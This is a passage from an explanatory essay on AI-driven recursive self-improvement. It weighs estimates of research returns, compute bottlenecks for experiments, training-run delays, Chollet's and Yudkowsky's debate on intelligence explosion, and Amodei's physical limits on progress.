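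Two variants give similar results. In one, AI gradually speeds up research over five years before taking it over completely, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to about 30%. That variant also starts with a higher r and more room for improvement, so the increase isn't due only to the gradual start.

The other variant accounts for the time needed to train new models. A training run for a leading model can take three months or more. If software efficiency doubled every two weeks, a company couldn't use the gains while each new model took that long to train. Eth and Davidson answer that the company could use part of each gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a run could finish in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computation. When the simulation requires training time to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles,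 the probabilities barely change. Chan and colleagues are less sure. They note that developers could also improve an existing model without retraining it, but say nobody knows how far either approach can go.

### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries increased agricultural research spending by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

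The best-known evidence concerns Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips were getting much harder to improve, and the doublings continued only because companies kept spending more on research. Thorstad uses this finding against Bostrom, who assumed that roughly constant effort had produced the growth and concluded that improvement must have been getting easier.

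This is a strong objection to Bostrom's example, but the newer model assumes that each improvement makes the next one harder, an effect represented by β. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth include this assumption. In the newer model, runaway improvement depends on whether the workforce grows fast enough to compensate for the rising difficulty.

Chips did very well by that test. Over the 43 years that Bloom and colleagues studied, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, which gives a ratio of about 5. Eth and Davidson cite Davidson's similar estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for AI chips, but say these may be somewhat too high. Bloom and colleagues also measured research by spending on equipment as well as people, and Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower when only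 labour grows. Even so, research productivity can fall a long way in a field whose r is well above 1. Better chips never supplied the industry with proportionally more engineers, so chip improvement did not run away.

The record in drug and crop research is less encouraging. A workforce that doubled with each improvement would not have got far in drug research, where approvals per dollar fell 40-fold. Davidson and Houlden accept that most fields have worse returns than software, and the last step in their adjustment of r assumes that software will become more like those fields. It is hard to tell whether a single large reduction is enough, because all the data come from before AI did much of the research.

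Thorstad's second point is harder to answer. High returns at one time don't show that high returns will last, and the claim he disputes depends on them lasting while AI becomes far more intelligent than any person. He gives the example of world population, which grew so fast in the mid-twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead. Estimates of r from image recognition could mislead in the same way, since they cover roughly a decade of work in an unusually productive field.

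Davidson and Houlden partly build this into their model by making r fall to zero as software nears its limit. But they assume that r falls in equal steps, which they say could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might worsen much sooner, or they might stay good until the last tenfold improvement. Thorstad's argument doesn't establish which, but it is a good reason to distrust forecasts that cover many powers of ten.

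Thorstad also objects that intelligence grows more slowly than the quantities underlying it. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on a chip grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The Forethought forecast avoids much of this problem by measuring progress in years, with each year corresponding to a tenfold increase in effective compute. A thousandfold increase therefore counts as three years of progress rather than a thousandfold gain in intelligence. It remains unclear what those years of progress would amount to in practice, and what it means to say that a more able AI is worth a definite number of extra copies.

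### How much rests on guesswork

Some critics accept the equation but doubt the numbers that go into it. They include Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues rely on. In another calculation, Ho and Whitfill used data from AI companies and found that the returns fell below 1 after they allowed for the role of chips. Their figures can therefore support either side, depending on what counts as an input.

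Chan and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses of this kind. The supply of chips grew rapidly during the years the data cover, so more computing power may have caused some of the progress credited to researchers. If so, the true r on fixed chips would be lower. The estimates also measure how efficiently developers train models, but the number of copies depends more directly on how efficiently they run them. Finally, the estimates use the number of people publishing papers to represent research effort, which could make the estimate of r too high or too low.

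Correcting for other omissions would raise r. Most estimates ignore improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools for agents. They also treat a more able researcher as equal to some number of ordinary ones, but perhaps no number of ordinary researchers could replace an exceptional one. If so, gains in ability are worth more than the model assumes.

Davidson and Houlden mostly accept the charge of guesswork, writing that "we don't put much faith in the specific numbers". They defend only the broad finding that progress could easily be three times as fast for a year and might be ten times as fast. Their wide ranges guard against false precision, but not against the ranges being in the wrong place. Halving both ends of the range for r would cut the chance of acceleration from about 60% to 27%, and some critics propose larger corrections. The broad finding is more robust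 because much of it depends on the initial jump, but the estimate of that jump is based on a handful of opinions.

AI researchers were divided on this even before agents did much of their work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports their views on the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress in general could become more than ten times as fast within five years. This goes further than Forethought's argument. The median respondent gave it a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct, the same answer as in earlier surveys going back to 2016.

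Better evidence would require changing one input at a time, which isn't possible with historical data. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers. If teams with far fewer chips made nearly as much progress, a growing population of copies on fixed hardware could plausibly keep speeding up its own improvement. If those teams fell far behind, many of the extra copies would have little to do.

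## The case that computing power for experiments sets the pace

On the compute view, most of the AI copies in a runaway scenario would be waiting to run experiments, because they could propose far more ideas than a company's chips could test.

### Why AI research needs experiments

Suppose a researcher thinks of a new way to adjust a model's weights during training. Researchers can seldom tell from theory alone whether such a change will work, so the researcher trains one small model with it and another without it, and compares them. If the change helps, the researcher tries it on larger models, because some techniques work at one size and fail at another. A company will usually want these results before it risks the change in a training run that takes months.

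Every experiment uses chips. The hypothetical developer in the section on copies had enough of them to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, or about 1.8 × 10²⁷ a year. If half of the chips ran copies and the other half ran experiments, there would be 290,000 copies, and each could use about 3 × 10²¹ operations a year on experiments. That is enough for one experiment a year about 1/160,000 the size of the developer's full training run. If each experiment had to be 1% of the size of the full run, all the copies together could run about 180 a year. In a team of 1,000 people with the same chips for experiments, each person would have 290 times as much computing power for experiments as each copy.

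The developer could move chips from copies to experiments, but it would have fewer copies. OpenAI has recently done the opposite. In a July 2026 statement that Cunningham and colleagues quote, it said the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, although the starting share was probably very small.

### What five researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, whose estimates Davidson and Houlden used in their forecast. The interviewers described the workforce from that forecast, which had 900 times the labour (30 copies of each person, thinking 30 times as fast). The copies ran on their own chips, and the company's supply of chips for experiments and training kept growing at the usual rate, so the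 scenario was more generous than one with a fixed supply.

| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years' progress in 2 years, 30 years' in 10 |
| 2 | 2–10 times | 5 years' progress in 18 months |
| 3 | 8–11 times, possibly 35–120 | 60 years' progress in 3 years |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' progress in under 4 months, 10 years' in 3 or 4 years |
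| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' progress in 1 year, 10 years' in 1 or 2 |

None of the researchers expected a speed-up close to 900-fold, and most gave the running time of experiments as the main reason. One said a shortage of chips had already created a backlog of work. The researchers expected copies to help most with small experiments, where writing the code often takes longer than running it. Most of the time in a large experiment goes to running it, and researchers have usually fixed the bugs in smaller trials beforehand.

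The interviewees disagreed widely about how much waste the copies could remove. Researcher 5 thought that experiments without bugs would finish only 5% faster, while researchers 3 and 4 thought they would finish two to five times as fast. This may be partly because they defined "bug" differently. A broad definition includes running an experiment that turns out to address the wrong question, and one interviewee thought that avoiding such mistakes would save a great deal.

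They also differed on whether the speed-up would last. Researcher 4 expected progress to be ten times faster at first but only about three times faster over a longer period, which would make sense if the copies soon used up the improvements that need few chips. Researcher 1 expected the speed-up to grow from 1.5 times to three times.

The interviews took place in March 2024, before agents did much of the coding at AI companies. The interviewers found the five through their own contacts, and Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. A broader sample might well have given lower estimates.

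### A formula for the bottleneck

Economists often describe how far one input can replace another with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is research compute and L is the labour of people and AI copies. All three are relative to their present levels, so each starts at 1. The weight α sets how much compute matters at the start, and ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1/(1−ρ). When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the scarcer input limits the pace of progress.

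Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, applies this formula to AI research with α at 0.5. For the 900-fold increase in labour, with chips for experiments fixed and ρ at −0.5, the bracket comes to 0.5 + 0.5/30, or about 0.517, because 900^−0.5 is 1/30. Raising this to the power of −2 makes progress 3.7 times as fast. With unlimited labour, the second term disappears and the result is 0.5^−2, or 4, so the 900-fold increase already produces nearly all the benefit that labour can bring.

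| ρ | σ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.7 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | No limit |

At ρ = 0 the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), so 900 times the labour makes progress 30 times as fast (√900). Davidson and Houlden's 15-fold speed-up comes from this case, after a deduction for duplicated work.

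The interviewees' estimates cover most of the range in the table, so they do little to narrow it. Studies of other industries point to the upper rows. Researchers at Epoch AI used a figure for American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4, to argue that a loop based on software alone would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. According to the Forethought note, estimates from the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the speed-up to between twofold and 100-fold.

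The note gives several reasons to distrust these figures for AI research. They typically come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, and the formula has never been tested over thousandfold changes. Estimates of ρ also tend to be closer to zero over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. Fast-thinking copies might reorganise a research programme in weeks, whereas a factory might take years.

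α has a large effect on the answer, though the note treats it as less important than ρ. If companies spend their money sensibly, α should be close to compute's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. Setting α at two-thirds reduces the speed-up from 3.7 to 2.2 when ρ is −0.5, from 10 to 4.2 when ρ is −0.2, and from 30 to 9.7 when ρ is 0. Compute's share of research spending may be somewhat lower than two-thirds, because the estimate also covers the final training runs.

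The bottleneck also affects whether the loop can keep accelerating. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the conditions for this, assuming AI can fully replace human researchers. In the notation of the previous section, if σ is above 1, acceleration requires λ to exceed β, which is the same as r being above 1. If σ is exactly 1, it requires (1−α)λ to exceed β, because only part of the research effort grows with software. The earlier example of acceleration, where λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, fails this condition if α is 0.5. If σ is below 1, total research effort has a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

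### What companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how a company's spending changes when computing power gets cheaper relative to researchers. If the company buys so much more compute that compute's share of spending rises, compute readily replaces labour and σ is above 1, but if that share falls, σ is below 1.

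Computing power became far cheaper relative to pay over the period, and compute's share of spending rose. Whitfill and Wu therefore got a σ of 2.58 when they measured compute in operations, meaning that a 1% fall in its relative price went with a 2.58% rise in computing power per employee. On that result, copies could replace a good deal of research compute.

They then repeated the analysis with near-frontier experiments in place of operations. If a useful test has to be close to the size of the largest models, it needs more compute as those models grow. To calculate how many such experiments each company could run, they divided its research compute by the compute it used for training. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the margin of error easily includes zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

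The same spending can support either answer, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the price of a computing operation halves and a company buys six times as much computing power per researcher. Its spending on compute per researcher triples, so it appears to be readily substituting compute for researchers. But suppose its largest models now also take six times as much computing to train. Each near-frontier experiment then costs three times as much, and each researcher can run only as many as before. Measured in experiments, the company appears not to be substituting at all, because it paid triple the price rather than run fewer.

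Whitfill and Wu see merit in both approaches. The data on operations are better, but if that version were correct, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and it did. They conclude that the prospects for a software intelligence explosion depend heavily on whether progress needs experiments near the size of the largest models. Both results mostly held when they changed the sample. However, calculating compute prices differently reduced the 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line, though they still describe this as a similar result.

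Their weakest figure is research compute, which companies rarely publish. They assumed from a press report about OpenAI in 2024 that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, even though the σ of −0.10 is meant to describe how companies substitute between such experiments and labour. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong because of the assumption.

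Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs 10%. If a near-frontier experiment uses 1% of the compute of a final run, OpenAI could have run 900 of them, compared with 33 under the earlier assumption. Such an error would not affect the estimate of σ if it were the same every year, but it would if the true ratio changed over time.

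Two papers from the autumn of 2026 don't offer a better estimate. Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a σ of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, but borrows it from an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy. This σ measures how well different research tasks substitute for one another. The paper leaves computing power for experiments out of its model, so a shortage of chips can't stop the loop in any of its simulations. The loop accelerates in 49% of them.

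As a cheaper alternative to randomly assigning computing budgets, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help estimate α but would reveal little about ρ. With α at 0.5, doubling labour alone raises the pace 1.37-fold if ρ is −0.5 and 1.41-fold if ρ is 0. No manager could tell these apart, yet with unlimited labour the increase is capped at 4-fold if ρ is −0.5 and has no cap if ρ is 0.

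### Getting more from the same chips

The Forethought note argues that researchers need experiments, and that better software reduces the computing power each one requires. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. Both inputs in the formula then grow together, so the ceiling rises as the software improves.

This works only if models of a given ability remain worth testing. If experiments have to use models about as capable as the best ones, and a company uses the same gains to make its best models more capable, it can't run any more useful experiments than before. It could stop making its models more capable for a while and use the gains to run more experiments and more copies, but each copy would then need less computing power without becoming more intelligent.

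A technique that fails on small models may still work on large ones. One researcher interviewed pointed out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. An AI copy that tested it only on small models could have rejected one of the most useful techniques in the field. Copies would run less of this risk if they could better judge how large a model must be for a test to be informative, and one interviewee expected them to be better calibrated than people about what to try at a large scale.

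There is also some evidence that improvements have been greater at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms became about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. This may be partly because companies were buying more chips every year and so had good reason to look for methods that suited larger models. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might find more methods that work at small scale.

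Copies could also choose better experiments. Research projects vary greatly in value, and a workforce with better judgement could run more of the most valuable ones on the same chips. The Forethought note cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, rather than an average one. Standard estimates of ρ leave this out because they count extra workers but not better or faster ones. However, the interviewees were divided, and one thought that near-optimal choices would not be much better than those competent researchers already make, partly because noisy results limit how well anyone can choose.

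Some improvements, such as better instructions and tools for agents, need few experiments of any size. According to the note, computing power would be a bottleneck only if every route to better AI needed a lot of it, since a company could otherwise switch to whichever route made the best use of its copies. But the routes that need the least computing power to test may also be the first to stop yielding improvements. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses a chip at 50% of its potential. Copies can test changes to such code quickly, but they can never do more than double its speed. And if two parts of a process each use half the computing power, cutting one part's use to zero only doubles the efficiency of the whole.

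### Why history hasn't settled the question

In Whitfill and Wu's data, compute's share of companies' spending rose, which is the opposite of what should happen if computing power and labour are poor substitutes. With a strongly negative ρ, the growth of computing power should have made researchers the scarce input and shifted budgets towards them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or at least a millionfold per decade. Research compute has presumably grown enormously too, and much faster than the number of researchers. In the formula, a 1,000-fold rise in computing power per researcher reduces compute's share of spending from 50% to 20% if ρ is −0.2, and to 3% if ρ is −0.5.

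That is good evidence against a strict bottleneck in raw computing power, but much weaker evidence against a bottleneck in near-frontier experiments. A company whose models keep getting bigger has to buy more computing power every year just to run the same number of these experiments, so it would spend a growing share of its budget on compute even if the bottleneck were severe.

The Forethought note replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI chips. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving without an obvious slowdown. This weakens the case that computing power for experiments strictly limits progress. However, worldwide totals may be misleading, because a few leading companies may account for most of the progress and could have expanded their experiments in step with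 their training runs.

The note also argues that it is hard to believe unlimited superintelligent researchers would make software progress less than ten times as fast as today. This judgement rules out most of the economic estimates, but it is based on reasoning and conversations with AI researchers. Not everyone in the field would share it, since Researcher 1 in the interviews expected at most a threefold speed-up from 900 times the labour.

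The Forethought note estimates that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. It describes the difference between those values as minor until labour has grown more than 1,000-fold, but 900 times the labour already gives a speed-up of 10 at ρ = −0.2 and 30 at ρ = 0. With 100,000 times the labour, the speed-ups are 20 and 316. The note gives a 10–40% chance that, despite the bottleneck, effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware, which would be about five years of progress at the recent rate.

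### The wait for a full training run

The length of a training run limits progress separately from the amount of computing power available. If each run takes 100 days, a company can complete only three in a row in a year, however many copies of the AI it has. Large experiments cause the same kind of delay when each depends on the result of the last.

Shortening training runs, as Eth and Davidson propose, uses up efficiency gains that could have improved the models. Suppose efficiency doubles with each new model. If a company used the whole gain to save time, its runs would take 100 days, then 50, then 25, but each model would have no more effective training than the one before. If it divided the gain evenly, each run would be about 29% shorter and each model would have about 41% more effective training. Successive runs would then take 100, 71, 50 and 35 days, and the total would stay under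 a year no matter how many runs followed.

Some steps would be harder to shorten. Training is a long sequence of adjustments to the model's weights, each starting from the result of the last, so adding chips can speed it up only so far. A company may also want to test each model before letting it take over the research. If testing took two weeks, there could be at most 26 generations a year, even if training were instantaneous.

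A company could also improve the model it already has. One researcher in the Forethought interviews noted that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) uses only a small fraction of a company's computing power. This researcher thought that a shortage of skilled people limits fine-tuning more than a shortage of chips does, so copies could produce many specialised versions of a model. Copies could also build better tools for the model without training it further. Another interviewee suggested having copies work together on hard problems and produce better training data for their successors. That could make the next model much stronger, but the copies would still have to wait for its training run to finish.

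## The case that intelligence depends on a whole civilization

The compute view assumes that enough clever copies, given enough chips, could do what AI researchers do. François Chollet, a Google engineer who had created the AI programming library Keras, challenged that assumption in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that people's ability to solve hard problems comes mostly from the society around them, so a better brain on its own would change little.

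### Chollet's argument

Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the AI safety institute he co-founded. In the passages Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet starts from the claim that no intelligence is truly general. He says an octopus's brain is suited to an octopus's life, as a human brain is to human life, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. In a 2019 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*, he added that intelligence comes from a brain, a body and an environment working together. Unlike the height of a building, he said, it isn't a property of one thing in isolation.

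On this view, a brain's surroundings limit what it can achieve. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Very clever people today rarely achieve results in proportion to their IQ, which Chollet took as a sign that something other than their brains holds them back. He said in the interview that Einstein achieved what he did because he met a big problem at the right time, and that Einstein might otherwise have remained a patent clerk.

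Chollet also argued that people keep most of their ability outside their brains. Someone who writes a note or a computer program puts a little of their thinking where others can build on it. Civilization, with its books, computers and institutions, can therefore solve problems far too large for one person. He expected civilization to produce superhuman AI eventually, but he thought such an AI, like a single person, could not design something greater than itself.

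His last premise is that self-improving systems are common and don't explode. Science, for example, produces better computers and instruments, which speed up science. But in AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, an extract from the same interview, he said that science uses exponentially more people and computing power to make progress at a steady rate. He cited work by Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the importance of major discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years. The total importance of each period's discoveries stayed roughly flat in physics, biology and medicine.

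Chollet blamed what he called exponential friction. As a field advances, newcomers have more to learn, researchers have more colleagues to keep up with, and the remaining experiments cost more. He expected a self-improving AI to meet the same friction, though he called this an intuition, not a proof.

### How general a mind can be

Chollet supported his first premise with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that most possible problems have no pattern, whereas the real world is full of patterns.

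He illustrated this with a rule from probability theory for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives this chance of heads on the next flip:

(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule estimates the chance of heads at 151/227, or about two-thirds. A program that always predicts heads with 73% confidence does slightly better than the rule on a coin with exactly that bias, but badly on most others. The rule nearly matches the program on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and can also learn that a different coin lands heads only 7% of the time. A person is more general still, and would soon notice if heads and tails strictly alternated, while the rule would keep giving odds close to even.

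The theorem is therefore compatible with one mind being much more general than another. Yudkowsky's other example is that people can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't, although evolution prepared neither for it. Chollet's weaker point, that even a very general mind needs some experience of a particular environment, still holds. Yudkowsky accepts this but sees no reason why it should take three decades instead of three days.

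### Whether brains are the bottleneck

Yudkowsky also rejects the evidence from gifted people, because human brains are all much alike. Einstein's wasn't 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than average. Even the cleverest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, and it would have been a mistake to conclude from this that no brain could.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone has seldom given anyone great influence. He mentions William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy who achieved little as an adult. But Barak thinks that simulating a population of average people would speed up science if the simulated population were larger and ran faster than the real one.

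Yudkowsky proposed a similar test, in which AI researchers think 1,000 times as fast but have only ordinary computers. He guessed that progress might be 50 times as fast, but the formula in the previous section gives at most about 32 times (√1000). Even a much smaller gain would show that human thinking is one of the bottlenecks.

Gifted people are poor evidence about this scenario, because each is one extra brain in surroundings that stay the same. A company could add many copies of an AI at once, and much of an AI researcher's working environment is software that the copies could improve.

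### What steady progress shows

Barak, unlike Chollet, says science has been accelerating because each advance provides tools for the next. Yudkowsky points to the exponential growth of the world economy. He broadly agrees that science has advanced at a steady rate in recent decades, but he blames human bureaucracies for this and doesn't expect a single, unified AI to have that problem.

Part of this disagreement is about units. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, so its output in dollars grows exponentially while the number of doublings rises in a straight line. Nielsen's experts were judging how big a step each discovery was, which is probably closer to counting doublings. Their ratings could therefore stay flat while what technology can do grew exponentially.

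Steady progress that requires growing research effort also doesn't rule out acceleration once AI does the research. Chip-making followed that pattern, yet its returns to research (r) were well above 1, the threshold for acceleration.

Chollet's explanation of the steady rate also weakens his conclusion. He suggested that society adjusts its spending on science to keep progress at about the pace people expect. If so, the historical pace partly reflects how much research people chose to fund, and is weak evidence of what would happen if a company suddenly had millions of extra researchers.

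The friction argument still has supporters. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that models are becoming central to AI development but expects friction to keep the trend closer to linear than exponential. The futurist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Such an estimate can change with new data, unlike Chollet's general claim about self-improving systems.

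### Many small contributions

Robin Hanson, an economist who debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky at length, holds a related view. He thinks progress is the sum of many small contributions from specialists and firms across an economy, so no single project can get far ahead by improving itself. This view doesn't require progress to be slow, and Yudkowsky expected Hanson to reject the idea that all systems improve at a roughly linear pace.

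The strength of this argument depends on how many of the improvements an AI company relies on are its own. Suppose the company makes 5% of them, and chipmakers, universities and other firms make the rest. If copies let the company produce its share ten times as fast, overall progress speeds up by only 45%. If the company makes half of the improvements itself, progress becomes 5.5 times as fast. A few leading companies may account for most of the recent progress in AI software, which would put them nearer the second case, but they depend much more on other firms for chips.

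Yudkowsky gives examples of a single agent beating a large group. Garry Kasparov, the world's best chess player, won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with help from four chess masters. The chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo Zero surpassed what all of human civilization had achieved at their games. AlphaGo Zero did so after only three days of playing against itself.

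Kasparov's win is weak evidence against Chollet, who could reply that Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players. AlphaGo Zero is stronger evidence, because it used no human games. However, a program can use the rules of Go to generate as much accurate experience as it needs. AI research is only partly like this. Agents can run many experiments on computers, but they have no exact rules for predicting how a large new model will behave.

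### Inheriting what people have written

If so much human ability is stored outside the brain, an AI that can read the records and use the tools might simply acquire that ability. Yudkowsky raised this possibility when he asked why an AI couldn't "eat the Internet". He also saw no reason for knowledge stored in external tools to slow down an AI with a fast, continuous connection to them.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "content overhang" for a situation in which a large stock of written knowledge exists before a system can absorb it. An AI that reasoned well but read badly, for example, could make almost no use of the world's libraries. A modest improvement in its reading would let it use all of them, and it could suddenly become far more capable without discovering anything new. The more of its ability a civilization has written down, the bigger the jump would be. Chollet's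 premise about external knowledge would then be a reason to expect sudden progress.

Language models have since learned to read, and they have probably already made much of this gain. Developers trained a series of models on a large part of the public internet while also improving their methods and buying more chips, so the benefit arrived over several years. A new model trained on the same pages learns less that earlier models didn't know. Some gains remain, since a model that reads better might connect findings from distant fields. Companies and laboratories also hold private records that few models have been trained on.

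Developers also use models to create new training material. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how a model can write many mathematics problems and keep only the ones whose answers prove correct. This works well in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is easier than finding it, but it is much less useful for learning which research question deserves a year's work.

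Tacit knowledge, which people have but have not written down, is another reason to doubt that reading alone is enough. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the newsletter writer invertedpassion (2026) describes a $10 billion industry that hires experts to turn their work into training exercises for AI. An expert in cross-border acquisitions, for instance, might design a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets and rules for judging success. AI companies buy thousands of these exercises, which they would be unlikely to do if AI could already learn the same skills from the internet.

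The industry also shows that some tacit knowledge can be transferred to an AI, and that a developer pays for the transfer only once, however many copies it runs. But experts can only write rules for what they know how to judge. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. He expects people to then do the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential.

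In one experiment that Salvaggio discusses, AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished AI papers, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering, but they kept following approaches that had plainly failed and made poor use of feedback. They had tools and broad knowledge of the research literature, but they hadn't acquired the judgement of the people who wrote it. The experiment covered only two papers. Narayanan, whose own research found similar weaknesses, thinks developers might overcome them soon.

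Even if an AI read perfectly, it would learn only what civilization already knows. To discover something new, it has to take part in research, where it depends on other people's equipment, data and criticism, as human researchers do. It is a very unusual participant, though, because it knows something about every field and can run as many copies at once.

### A society of copies

Chollet's essay mainly argued against the idea of a single brain that makes itself smarter. A company running a million copies of an AI would have something more like Barak's simulated population, which could divide up problems, write down results and check each other's work. The copies would also have civilization's books and tools, so they wouldn't need to build their own.

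Copying almost entirely removes one of Chollet's sources of friction, the ever-longer training that human researchers need. Yudkowsky points out in his reply that new copies can skip this training. But the cost of experiments stays the same, and copies still have to keep up with each other's findings.

Copies of an AI may also be too similar to work as a research community. Salvaggio compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, which produces noise instead of new information. Narayanan warns that ideas become more alike when everyone uses the same few models, although he thinks it is too early to tell whether this will hurt companies that rely on AI for research.

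Go provides an example of the danger. An opinion article, El Financiero's *¿Será realmente la Inteligencia Artificial General (AGI) la “última invención”?*, describes how researchers in 2023 found a way for an amateur to beat the best Go programs reliably. The amateur steered them into unusual positions that their training hadn't covered. Such programs learn largely by playing against themselves, and they still had the weakness after millions of games. A company could reduce the risk by training copies differently or by setting some to attack the others' work, but it would need to know that the copies really differed.

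A large output from the copies would not prove progress either. Chollet said in a May 2024 comment, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that using AI to write 100 times as many papers would slow science down, because research doesn't suffer from a lack of "verbose, low-signal, high-noise papers". This is a fair objection to unchecked papers, but it applies less to software changes, which copies can often test before anyone has to read about them.

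### Chollet's later views

Chollet now expects machines to reach general intelligence much sooner than his 2017 essay suggested. In that essay, he wrote that people would develop superhuman AI "collectively over centuries". According to Summify, which publishes automated summaries of videos, he said in a March 2026 interview that artificial general intelligence could arrive as early as 2030.

Chollet had already softened his view of existing systems. He designed ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that tests whether an AI can adapt to unfamiliar problems. In a comment Willison posted in January 2025, Chollet wrote that a system that passes the test has some fluid intelligence and isn't relying purely on memorised skill. He added that little can be inferred from a pass about how intelligent the system is.

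In 2026, Chollet described a general AI that might be a program of fewer than 10,000 lines working from a large store of knowledge. This fits his earlier premise that most ability lies outside the brain, but it also assumes that a machine can use that knowledge. His company, Ndea, prioritizes recursive self-improvement over building ever-larger models and aims to remove people from the process. He could still expect friction to prevent runaway improvement, since he never denied in his 2017 essay that systems can improve themselves.

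## The case that the physical and social world sets the pace

An AI that had absorbed everything people have written would still have to wait for cells to grow, builders to finish datacentres and people to change how they work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks such delays would spread a burst of progress over years instead of days. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

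### Amodei's five limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Millions of copies run at once, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. They have no bodies, but they can use the internet, give people instructions and control laboratory equipment. He calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what would limit them.

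An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei argues that intelligence works the same way, and that people should ask how much a task would benefit from more of it. He lists five things that could keep the benefit small:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and so do hardware projects and conversations with people. When each experiment builds on the last, the delays add up.
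- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. A huge increase in computing power would extend a forecast of three bodies orbiting one another only slightly.
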